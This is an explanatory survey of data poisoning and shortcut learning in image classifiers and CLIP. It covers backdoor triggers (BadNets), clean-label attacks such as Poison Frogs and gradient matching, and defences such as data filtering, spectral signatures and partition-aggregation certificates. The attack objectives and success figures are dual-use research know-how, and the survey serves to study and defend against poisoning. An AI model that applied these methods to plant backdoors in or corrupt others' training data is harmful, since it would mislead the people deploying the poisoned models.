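# Data poisoning and shortcut learning in image classifiers trained on web-scale data

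## How image classifiers learn from scraped data

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a list, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers give it labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Training can use any cue that improves the match, even one unrelated to the object. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the classifier learns to treat grass as evidence for "cow".

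Research on shortcut learning covers cues of this kind that got into the data by accident, while research on data poisoning covers deliberate changes to the data. An attacker may make these changes to control or damage the finished model, or people may alter their own photographs or drawings before posting them because they do not want them used for training. The two fields developed separately until about 2021, when researchers found that many poisons work by creating shortcuts. By then, developers had also begun training on hundreds of millions of pictures collected from the web, where anyone can post one.

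### Training and testing

An image classifier receives each picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a small dataset often used in research on both data poisoning and shortcut learning, contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 3,072 numbers per picture. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes ten classes, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. The test set has exactly 1,000 pictures from each class, so random guessing gets 10% of them right, and this is the baseline for judging reports that poisoning has ruined a model.

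Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in the 3,072 values and produces ten scores, which a last step turns into probabilities that add up to 1. A formula called the training loss then measures how far the output is from the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. A network that guesses uniformly, giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, has a loss of 2.30. If it gives the correct label 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

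Gradient descent is the method that brings the loss down. For every parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The computer repeats this on small batches of pictures, going through the training set many times. The loss depends only on the label and the probability, so an answer that rests on the grass and an answer that rests on the cow score the same. (Gradient descent also tends to settle on the simpler of two cues, for reasons that have a literature of their own.)

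A large network can memorise its training pictures, so developers test it on pictures held back from training. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a common network of moderate size, on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, and it classified 94.8% of the test pictures correctly. Memorising cannot produce that accuracy, so the network must have learned regularities that hold beyond the training pictures. The accuracy alone doesn't show which regularities it learned.

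In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used a toy problem to show how a network can rely on an unintended feature. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, it did no better than chance, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

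At least three rules solve the original problem: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three pass a test set drawn at random from the same source as the training set, known as an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test set. Finding out which rule the network follows requires an out-of-distribution test set, whose pictures differ systematically from the training pictures. The network's design also affects which shortcuts it can take. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, and they note that a convolutional network, which is more usual for images, could not have taken the location shortcut.

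### Shortcuts and core features

A shortcut, or spurious cue, predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. A core feature is a property of the object itself that still predicts the label under new conditions. *DDB* (2025) gives an example from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task is to classify people as blond or not blond. Hair colour is the core feature. Most of the blond people in the dataset are women with long hair, so a network can label many images correctly by recognising women or long hair, but it will then make mistakes on blond men.

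*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field has no agreed formal definition of shortcut learning, partly because the data alone cannot determine which features are core. Researchers at TU Darmstadt and elsewhere illustrate this in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is a spurious cue when the task is to identify the type of bird, but it is the core feature when the task is to sort the same photographs by habitat, and the bird is then the spurious cue. Which features are core therefore depends on what the developer intends, which the labels only partly record.

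The same survey traces spurious cues to two origins. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water than landbirds do. Others come from the way people collected the data, such as a photographer's signature that appears on every waterbird picture and no landbird picture. Most cues from collection are accidental, but the survey counts data poisoning as a deliberate case.

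### From labelled photographs to captions

Hand labelling is slow and expensive. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, mention an estimate of several million dollars for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million labelled training pictures. Pictures from the web are a cheaper substitute because many already have text attached, such as a caption, a page title, or the description that web designers add for blind readers.

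Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used such text to train CLIP, a family of models at OpenAI. They searched for pictures whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 picture-text pairs per query. This gave them 400 million pairs, 8,000 times the number of training pictures in CIFAR-10.

CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 picture-caption pairs. In each batch, it compares every picture with every caption using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Only 32,768 of these roughly one billion comparisons are between true pairs. Training applies the cross-entropy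 loss described above in both directions, to matching each picture with its caption out of the 32,768 in the batch and each caption with its picture. Gradient descent then adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of true pairs move closer together and those of false pairs move apart.

This training procedure has no predefined classes such as "cat" or "truck". To classify a picture, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", then runs the sentences through the text encoder and the picture through the image encoder. The predicted class is the one whose sentence embedding is most similar to the picture's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has seen no labelled examples prepared for the task. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which had trained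 on all 1.28 million labelled pictures.

The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous, since "crane" could be a bird or a machine, and few captions on the web are a single word. Putting the class name after "a photo of a" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. A developer can also use the image encoder as a pretrained model without the sentences and train a small classifier on its embeddings.

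The approach is still in wide use. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) lists many successors that keep the two encoders and change the loss, the data or the scale. The datasets have also grown, from about 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions, an early set, to about 5 billion in LAION-5B, the largest public one. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues assembled 100 billion for *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). No one can look through collections of this size, and publishers often distribute them as lists of web addresses rather than images. Carlini and Terzis stress that the data goes from the web to the training procedure without any human review.

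More pictures from the same web repeat the same regularities, so variety alone may not remove accidental cues. Geirhos and colleagues raised this doubt in 2020, and results from the 100-billion set partly support it. Wang and colleagues found that the larger scale narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups of users but had no effect on the models' unwanted associations between gender and occupation.

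### Kinds of poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns from it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by their goal, and three of its categories concern training data.

Availability poisoning is meant to make the model inaccurate on ordinary images. It succeeds when clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, is low. This usually takes many poisoned images. According to *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), existing methods generally assume that the poisoner can alter every image in the training set.

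Targeted poisoning aims to change how a model classifies one chosen image. To make a CLIP model label a particular photograph "basketball", an attacker using Carlini and Terzis's method adds copies of that photograph to the training data, each with a different caption about basketball. Accuracy on other images stays about the same, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack.

A backdoor is a learned response to a trigger, a pattern such as a small checkerboard in the corner of an image. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images and pairs those images with a chosen label. The trained classifier then tends to assign that label to any image with the trigger and classifies other images normally. Researchers report both the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label, and accuracy on clean test images, which a backdoor attacker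 wants to keep high.

Attacks also differ in whether the labels stay correct. *CleanCLIP* (2023) describes both kinds on Conceptual Captions. For the dirty-label attacks, the researchers added a trigger to 1,500 random images and replaced their captions with captions for the target class, so anyone looking at a pair could see that the picture and text did not match. For the clean-label attack, they added the trigger only to images whose real captions contained the word "banana", so every caption was still correct. The model learned to connect the trigger with bananas because the two appeared together often enough.

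NIST considers clean-label poisoning the more realistic threat when someone other than the attacker assigns the labels, but says it typically requires more poisoned samples. Attacks that also control the labels are somewhat more realistic with captioned web data, because the person who posts an image often writes the accompanying text.

People who want to keep their pictures out of training use the same techniques for a different purpose. The protector adds a protective perturbation, a small change to the image before release, so that models learn little of use from it. An unlearnable example is an image with a protective perturbation aimed at classifiers. The trainer is the person who collects the images and trains on them, and a countermeasure is any step that lets the trainer learn from protected images anyway. The words "attacker" and "defender" are confusing here because Huang and colleagues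 call the protector the defender, while NIST uses "defender" for the person who trains the model and wants to keep poison out. A poisoning defence, in NIST's sense, finds or removes malicious data, trains around it, or bounds its effect.

### Perturbation limits and poisoning rates

A protector wants the altered picture to look the same as the original, so researchers limit how far each pixel value may move. The usual limit is 8/255, which is 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. A value of 100 can move only between 92 and 108, and a value of 3 only between 0 and 11, because the scale stops at 0. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value.

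The limit does not restrict how many values may change, so all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture can shift at once, each up or down independently. That is enough to form a pattern that a network can detect but a person cannot. Huang and colleagues took the figure from earlier work on adversarial examples, images altered to fool a finished model, where researchers had judged changes of this size imperceptible. The limit is a convention, and attacks that use a visible backdoor patch do not follow it.

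Papers give the amount of poison as a percentage of the training set, but small percentages are hard to picture. Carlini and Terzis used rates as low as 0.0001%, which is three images in Conceptual Captions. The table converts some rates into numbers of images.

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 (50,000) | Conceptual Captions (3 million) | CLIP's training set (400 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | less than 1 | 3 | 400 |
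| 0.01% | 5 | 300 | 40,000 |
| 1% | 500 | 30,000 | 4 million |
| 100% | 50,000 | 3 million | 400 million |

One person could post 300 pictures in an afternoon. Placing 40,000 takes organisation or automation, and 4 million is more than most attackers could manage. A poisoning rate that looks low in an experiment on a small dataset can be impractical on a large one, while an attack that needs only a fixed number of images needs a smaller share of the dataset as it grows.

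### Planted cues and natural ones

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) made the link between data poisoning and shortcut learning explicit. The leading availability poisons of the time added patterns that people could not see but that a simple linear rule could sort by label. Networks relied heavily on these patterns, which acted as deliberately made shortcuts.

Ordinary data also contains cues that work like backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats without changing the labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the prediction towards "cat". They then showed that an attacker doesn't need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a normal ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers have the same effect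 for "deer" on CIFAR-10. A detector that flags the hats would presumably flag the antlers too.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) similarly proves that, except on the smallest tabular datasets, a detector meant to work for every possible data distribution would need far more training data than is available. Neither result rules out detectors that make assumptions, and all practical defences make some, for instance that triggers are small or that poisoned images produce unusual activations inside the network. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. The practical question for research on both poisoning and shortcut learning is therefore how far, and on what assumptions, a training procedure can distinguish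 planted cues from natural ones.

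## Poisoning attacks and the first defences, 2006–2025

Research on data poisoning began with spam filters and network security. These systems train on messages that attackers have written, so researchers asked what an attacker could make a filter learn. Attacks on image classifiers followed in the 2010s. Some require control of the whole training process, while others need only a few hundred correctly labelled pictures.

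### Misleading samples with correct labels

In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) attacked Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) in network traffic. One version of Polygraph collected samples of a worm, found the byte strings they all shared, and blocked any traffic containing all of those strings. The idea was that a worm can scramble most of its contents but must keep the few bytes that exploit the weakness in its victim's software.

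The attacker in this study controlled only the contents of the worm, and every sample was a real worm with the correct label. In what the researchers called a dropped red herring attack, the attacker puts 400 meaningless strings into every copy, and the filter learns to block only copies that contain all 400. The attacker then leaves one string out of new copies, which pass the filter until it has collected one of them and updated itself. The attacker then leaves out another string, and the filter stops no new copies until this cycle has gone through all 400.

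Newsome and colleagues modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with a filter that monitored 1,000 addresses and updated instantly. An ordinary scrambled worm infected 4,990 machines before the filter had collected the five samples it needed. A worm with the red herrings infected 330,000.

A random version of the attack is less work, because the attacker doesn't have to watch for updates to the filter. Each copy of the worm includes each of α meaningless strings with probability p. After s samples, about αp^s of the strings have appeared in every sample. The filter requires all of these, so it misses any new copy that lacks one, and its expected miss rate is 1 − p^(αp^s). With 400 strings, p = 0.995 and 200 samples, about 147 strings have appeared in every sample. A new copy contains all 147 with probability 0.48, so the filter still misses 52% of new copies.

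Newsome and colleagues called the added strings "spurious features", and the strings worked as shortcuts that the attacker could switch off. Image researchers began describing their own poisons as shortcuts about fifteen years later.

A different version of Polygraph, which weighted each string by how much more often it occurred in worms than in ordinary traffic, withstood both red herring attacks. The researchers beat it by filling the worm with strings typical of a small share of legitimate requests. The filter then had to block those requests or let every worm through.

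### Optimising a single training point

The worm's author could work out the red herrings by hand, whereas Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used a computer to search for the most harmful training example. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only some training examples, the support vectors, determine where the boundary lies, so a single badly placed example can move it.

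Their attacker adds one example, x_c, with a wrong label. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. The researchers admitted that the second assumption is generally unrealistic, but noted that an attacker could use similar data instead. The attacker also holds a separate set of validation examples x_k with labels y_k of +1 or −1, and looks for the x_c that maximises

L(x_c) = Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k)),

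where f is the score from an SVM trained with x_c included. Each term is zero when the SVM puts a validation example well on the correct side, and grows as the example moves to the wrong side. The search method is gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed, and it adjusts the pixels of the poison instead of the parameters of the model.

Every change to x_c also changes the trained SVM, and the gradient has to account for this. As long as the same examples remain support vectors, the SVM's solution shifts smoothly as x_c moves, so the attacker can calculate the shift with a formula. The attacker moves x_c a small step along the gradient, updates the SVM and repeats.

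Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images, with 100 training images per experiment. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Giving one random image the wrong label did much less damage. The optimised images looked like blends of the two digits. For example, the attack straightened the lower stroke of a 7 labelled "1" to resemble a 1. Over repeated runs, the error grew steadily as the researchers added more poisoned images, but with training sets this small it varied a lot from run to run.

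No such formula exists for deep networks. An attacker would have to trace the effect of each pixel through thousands of steps of gradient descent, which takes too much computation to do exactly. According to *MetaPoison* (2020), early failed attacks led one group to conclude that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms.

### BadNets and the trigger

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) avoided the optimisation problem by giving the attacker far more control. In its scenario, a company pays a malicious supplier to train a network, or downloads a pretrained one from it. The supplier can change the training data, labels and training settings, or even set the parameters by hand. The customer fixes the network's design and tests its accuracy on images the supplier has never seen.

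The attacker adds copies of some training images to the data, each with a trigger and a wrong label, then trains the network as usual, optimising only the ordinary training loss. The trigger is the only cue that separates the mislabelled copies from the originals, so the network can easily reduce the loss by using it.

On MNIST, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every original image. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making a network mislabel one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered digits. In a network trained to label every triggered digit as one higher, they found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. The attack worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training data.

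They then moved to a dataset of 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs, with triggers the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, whether the trigger was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a customer could have noticed by checking each class separately.

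Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor partly survived retraining. They took a network with a backdoor for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish ones. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% when the trigger was present. The trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in a network that had never been backdoored.

The BadNets method needs only mislabelled pictures that contain the trigger, so someone who posts pictures on the web could use it without the supplier's control over training. Another attack from 2017 worked with about 50 such pictures. But a person who looks at the training data can see that the labels are wrong, and the attacker must still be able to put the trigger on the picture that the finished model will classify.

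### Feature collision

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) removed both obstacles. The attacker picks one target image, such as a photograph of a fish, and wants the trained model to classify it as a dog. Without altering the target or controlling the labels, the attacker only adds slightly altered pictures of dogs, which anyone would label "dog", to the training data. The attacker needs to know the network but not the rest of the training data.

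The attack uses the embedding of each picture in the network's second-to-last layer, which the last layer sorts into classes. Write f(x) for this embedding, t for the target and b for an ordinary picture from the class that the attacker wants. The poison p is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the poison towards the target in the network's internal representation, the second keeps its pixels close to the ordinary picture, and β sets the balance between them. The resulting image still looks like a dog to a person and is correctly labelled "dog", but its internal representation is close to that of the fish. When the trainer fits the last layer to the poisoned data, the boundary between the classes shifts to put the poison on the dog side, and the nearby fish ends up on that side too.

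Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning, in which the trainer keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only the last layer. They used InceptionV3, pretrained on ImageNet, and 900 training images each of dogs and fish. A single poisoned image made the model misclassify the target in all 1,099 trials, with a median confidence of 99.6%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. An earlier attack had succeeded in 57% of cases on the same task.

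The 100% success rate depends on the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 pictures, so it could fit every picture perfectly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that such a rate is not generally possible.

The attack was weaker when the trainer updated all the layers. A single poison image no longer worked, because the early layers adapted to represent it like other pictures of its class, while the target's representation stayed where it was. To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 different base pictures. These 50 poisons made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The attack succeeded on 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the network classified with the least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones. These tests used a small network that started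 from pretrained weights and had 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they didn't cover a modern classifier trained from scratch.

### Gradient matching

*MetaPoison* reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks that start from random parameters. It approximates the full optimisation problem by simulating a few steps of training and working backwards through them, using many partly trained networks so that the poison doesn't depend on any one of them. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Witches' Brew* that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 days on one graphics processor, whereas their own method took less than four hours.

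Geiping and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants an airport scanner to pass one particular bag as safe. The attacker can slightly alter a small share of the scanner's training images, usually less than 1%, but their labels stay correct. The attacker knows the network's design but not its random starting parameters, the order of the training images, or the random crops and flips that trainers routinely apply to them (data augmentation).

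If the attacker could add the picture of the bag itself with the label "safe", training would do the rest, because gradient descent would lower the loss on that pair. The method makes other pictures produce the same effect. Take a fixed, already trained network with parameters θ, and let g_target be the gradient of the loss for the target with the attacker's label. Let g_poison be the summed gradient for the altered pictures with their own correct labels. The attacker changes the pictures, within the pixel limit, to minimise

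1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. When it is close to 1, a training step that fits the poisoned images also moves the model towards the wrong label for the target.

The attacker picks images from the class that the target should be mistaken for, starts from random perturbations and takes 250 optimisation steps, with random crops and flips at each step so that the poison survives them during training. The attacker repeats this from eight random starts and keeps the set with the best alignment. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, training approaches a point where small changes to θ can't lower the attacker's loss. But the attacker aligns the gradients at only one value of θ, so the proof doesn't guarantee success. In the ResNet-18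 they measured, the alignment did stay positive throughout training.

On ImageNet, the attack fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 80% of the time. It changed 0.05% of the training pictures, about 640 images, by at most 8/255 per value. The researchers also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models they could not inspect. Even with a much looser limit of 32/255, the attacker's label came first in only one of five runs, though it reached the top five predictions in all of them.

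### How often targeted attacks work

These success rates depend heavily on the test conditions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that researchers had tested their attacks with different networks, training methods, dataset sizes and amounts of poison, so the published numbers could not be compared. Many attacks also became much weaker under small changes to the set-up. The paper introduced a benchmark that tests attacks under fixed conditions.

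Geiping and colleagues ran their attack, gradient matching, on the benchmark's version of CIFAR-10, in which the attacker may change the pixels in 1% of the pictures by up to 8/255 and the trainer starts from scratch. Over 100 fixed cases, none of the four earlier attacks, including Poison Frogs, averaged more than 2.67% success across three network designs. These conditions put Poison Frogs at some disadvantage, because Shafahi and colleagues had designed it mainly for transfer learning. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of cases on ResNet-18, the design used to make the poisons, but in only 8% on another design, VGG11. Making the poisons with several designs at once raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. In the researchers' own tests, which allowed pixel changes twice as large, the success rate on ResNet-18 had been 90%.

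An early version of gradient matching succeeded every time when the trainer did not use data augmentation, a routine training step, and 32.5% of the time when the trainer did. When the attacker also used augmentation while making the poison, the rate rose to 91.25%.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2025, found that attack success varied widely between targets even under identical conditions. The study used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 aeroplane images, trying to make networks misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes in turn, with eight newly trained networks per attempt. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack fooled all eight networks in 58.67% of the 900 attempts, but worked less than 40% of the time in 17.44%.

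Researchers suspected that images which are easy to classify are hard to poison. They trained 100 networks on unpoisoned data, each for 40 passes, and scored an image's ease by the share of checkpoints, across all networks and passes, that classified it correctly. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 aeroplane images with the highest scores and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Confidence at the end of training could not replace this score, because networks can end up confident about an image that they repeatedly misclassified earlier.

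The measure separates images at the extremes much better than those in the middle. Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144. It also failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where the images with the highest scores were sometimes easier to poison than those with the lowest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the networks having too few pictures per class to learn the classes well.

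They recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets. This makes sense for measuring an attack method's strength, but a trainer assessing the risk should probably look at the easy targets, because an attacker with several photographs of the same bag could choose the most vulnerable. The choice matters more when the attacker can alter less of the training data. At 0.1%, the attack worked 66.2% of the time on the easiest dogs and 26.3% on the hardest.

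### Filtering out unusual examples

The oldest defence against poisoning, data sanitisation, removes training examples that look unusual. For example, a filter might drop every picture that lies too far from the average of its class. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) worked out how much damage an attacker can still do with poisoned examples that pass such a filter.

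Suppose the trainer has n clean examples and the attacker adds εn poisons, all from the set F of points that the filter lets through. The trainer then chooses the parameters θ with the lowest total loss. Write L_clean(θ) for the average loss on the clean examples and ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss on a single point x with label y. Whatever the attacker adds, the clean loss of the trained model is at most

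min over θ of [ L_clean(θ) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y) ].

For any fixed θ, each poison adds at most the largest loss that a point in F can have, so the bracket is an upper limit on the total loss. The trainer picks the parameters with the lowest total, which can't exceed the limit for any θ. Since losses are never negative, the clean loss can't exceed that total. If some θ has a clean loss of 0.10, no point that passes the filter has a loss above 5 under that θ, and the attacker adds 3% poison, then the clean loss after the attack is at most 0.10 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.25.

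The bound shows that a filter needs to leave the attacker no points with a very high loss. In experiments with linear classifiers, the bound was reassuring for two binary image classification tasks, but on film reviews an attacker with 3% poison could still raise the test error from 12% to 23%. The bound assumes that the filter doesn't discard much useful clean data and that the attacker can't shift the filter itself. A filter that computes the class average from poisoned data breaks the second assumption, because the poisons move the average.

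Levine and Feizi (2020) note another limit in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, which is that the guarantee applies to average accuracy and not to any particular test image. A targeted attack barely changes the average, so it could succeed without violating the bound.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang then designed attacks to pass the filters. They placed poisons close together so that none looked isolated, and they wrote the filter's rules into the optimisation as constraints. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% despite the filtering. Older attacks, designed without defences in mind, failed against the same filters. A filter that stops existing attacks may therefore offer little protection against someone who knows how it works.

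Gradient matching gets past filters although it isn't designed to. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisoned images had much the same distribution as clean images inside the trained network, and that filters based on this representation did little better than guessing. They also tested differentially private training, which limits the influence of each image and adds random noise to the gradients. This weakened the attack, but pushing its success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

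### Spectral signatures

Backdoor poisons are easier to find because they all share one trigger. Tran, Li and Madry used this to build a filter for deep networks in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The trainer trains a network on the suspect data and then takes the pictures of one class, such as everything labelled "dog". For each picture i, the trainer records the embedding r_i from one of the network's last layers and subtracts the class average r̄.

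The next step is to find the direction v along which the centred embeddings vary the most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix they form. Each picture receives the score

((r_i − r̄) · v)².

If the class contains real dogs and triggered cats labelled "dog", the network has to represent the trigger strongly enough to outweigh the evidence for "cat". The two groups then have different average representations, and the direction between them can account for most of the variation. The triggered pictures receive high scores because they are the smaller group and so lie further from the overall average. The trainer removes the highest-scoring pictures, discarding somewhat more than the largest number of poisoned pictures expected, and trains a new network on the rest. On CIFAR-10, this removed most of the backdoors the researchers had planted.

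This works because training makes the trigger prominent. Two pictures that differ by a few pixels are close together as raw images, but a network that relies on those pixels represents them very differently. The method fails when the clean and poisoned images aren't far enough apart compared with the normal variation inside the class. The trainer also has to guess how many images are poisoned. A natural shortcut can produce the strongest direction too, an instance of the ambiguity that Khaddaj and colleagues later described.

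### A vote with a guarantee

Levine and Feizi proposed Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that, unlike filtering, doesn't need to identify poisoned images. The trainer divides the training set into k separate parts and trains one model on each, so a poisoned image can affect only one model. The models then vote on every test image, and the class with the most votes wins.

A picture's content alone must determine its part, so that an attacker who inserts a picture changes only one part. Levine and Feizi added up each picture's pixel values and used the remainder after dividing by k to choose the part. They also fixed the order of the pictures and the random seed for each model, so that the other k − 1 models come out exactly as they would have without the attack.

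Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 30 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 6 for other classes. The worst that one inserted picture can do is to turn a "cat" model into a "dog" model, which makes the result 29 to 15 and narrows the gap by two. After seven insertions, the result is 23 to 21 and "cat" still wins. An eighth makes it 22 to 22, and the method gives a tie to the class with the lower number. The certificate for a winning class c with n_c votes is therefore

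⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋,

where 1[c′ < c] equals 1 if the rival has the lower number and 0 otherwise, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Here this gives 8 if "cat" has the lower number and 7 if "dog" does, so the prediction tolerates at least seven insertions in either case.

The guarantee covers inserting any picture with any label, as well as deleting pictures, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Altering an existing picture counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the new version may go into a different part, so a certificate of seven covers only three altered pictures.

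The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR-10. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
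| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none, as fewer than half are correct |

A standard network trained on all 50,000 pictures reaches about 95% accuracy, so even the 50-model version loses roughly 25 percentage points to tolerate nine changes. More models allow a wider gap between the top two classes, but each model has fewer pictures to learn from and makes more mistakes, which narrows the gap again. The tradeoff is better on easier data such as MNIST, where 1,200 models tolerated 448 changes with 95.9% accuracy.

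Web-scale data makes the problem much worse. The certificate can never exceed half the number of models, and it reaches that only when they all agree. Tolerating 40,000 insertions, or 0.01% of CLIP's training set, would therefore take about 80,000 models, and more if any of them disagreed. Splitting the 400 million captioned pictures among 80,000 models would leave 5,000 for each, too few for a CLIP model to learn much. Total training time might not grow much, since each picture still goes to only one model, but every classification would require running all 80,000.

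*Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* improves the certificates by letting the models' training sets overlap in a controlled way, but a much better defence may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisons in a training set of N examples. The conjecture has been proved for several special cases. Ignoring constant factors, a defence that tolerated 40,000 poisons in 400 million pairs would need a learner that predicts accurately from about 10,000 clean pairs. If the conjecture is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to find learners that need less data.

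### Certified defences by 2026

The strongest certificates assume a weaker attacker, who can change labels but not pictures. For this case, Levine and Feizi let every model learn general visual features from all the pictures without labels, and divided only the labels among them. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models tolerated 392 changed labels for half the test images, with 89.0% accuracy. This is useful when a trainer trusts the pictures but not the people who labelled them, which is rarely the case with scraped data.

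Most recent progress continues along this line. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) questioned the pessimistic assumption that one changed label is enough to change a model's vote. They calculated how many changed labels each model could withstand, then found the fewest an attacker would need to overturn the ensemble's prediction. With one type of model on CIFAR-10, the median number of changed labels tolerated, measured over correctly classified images, was 219 for an ensemble of 10 models and 173 for one of 1,000. The smaller ensemble gave a better guarantee because each model had more training data, so changing its vote took more label changes.

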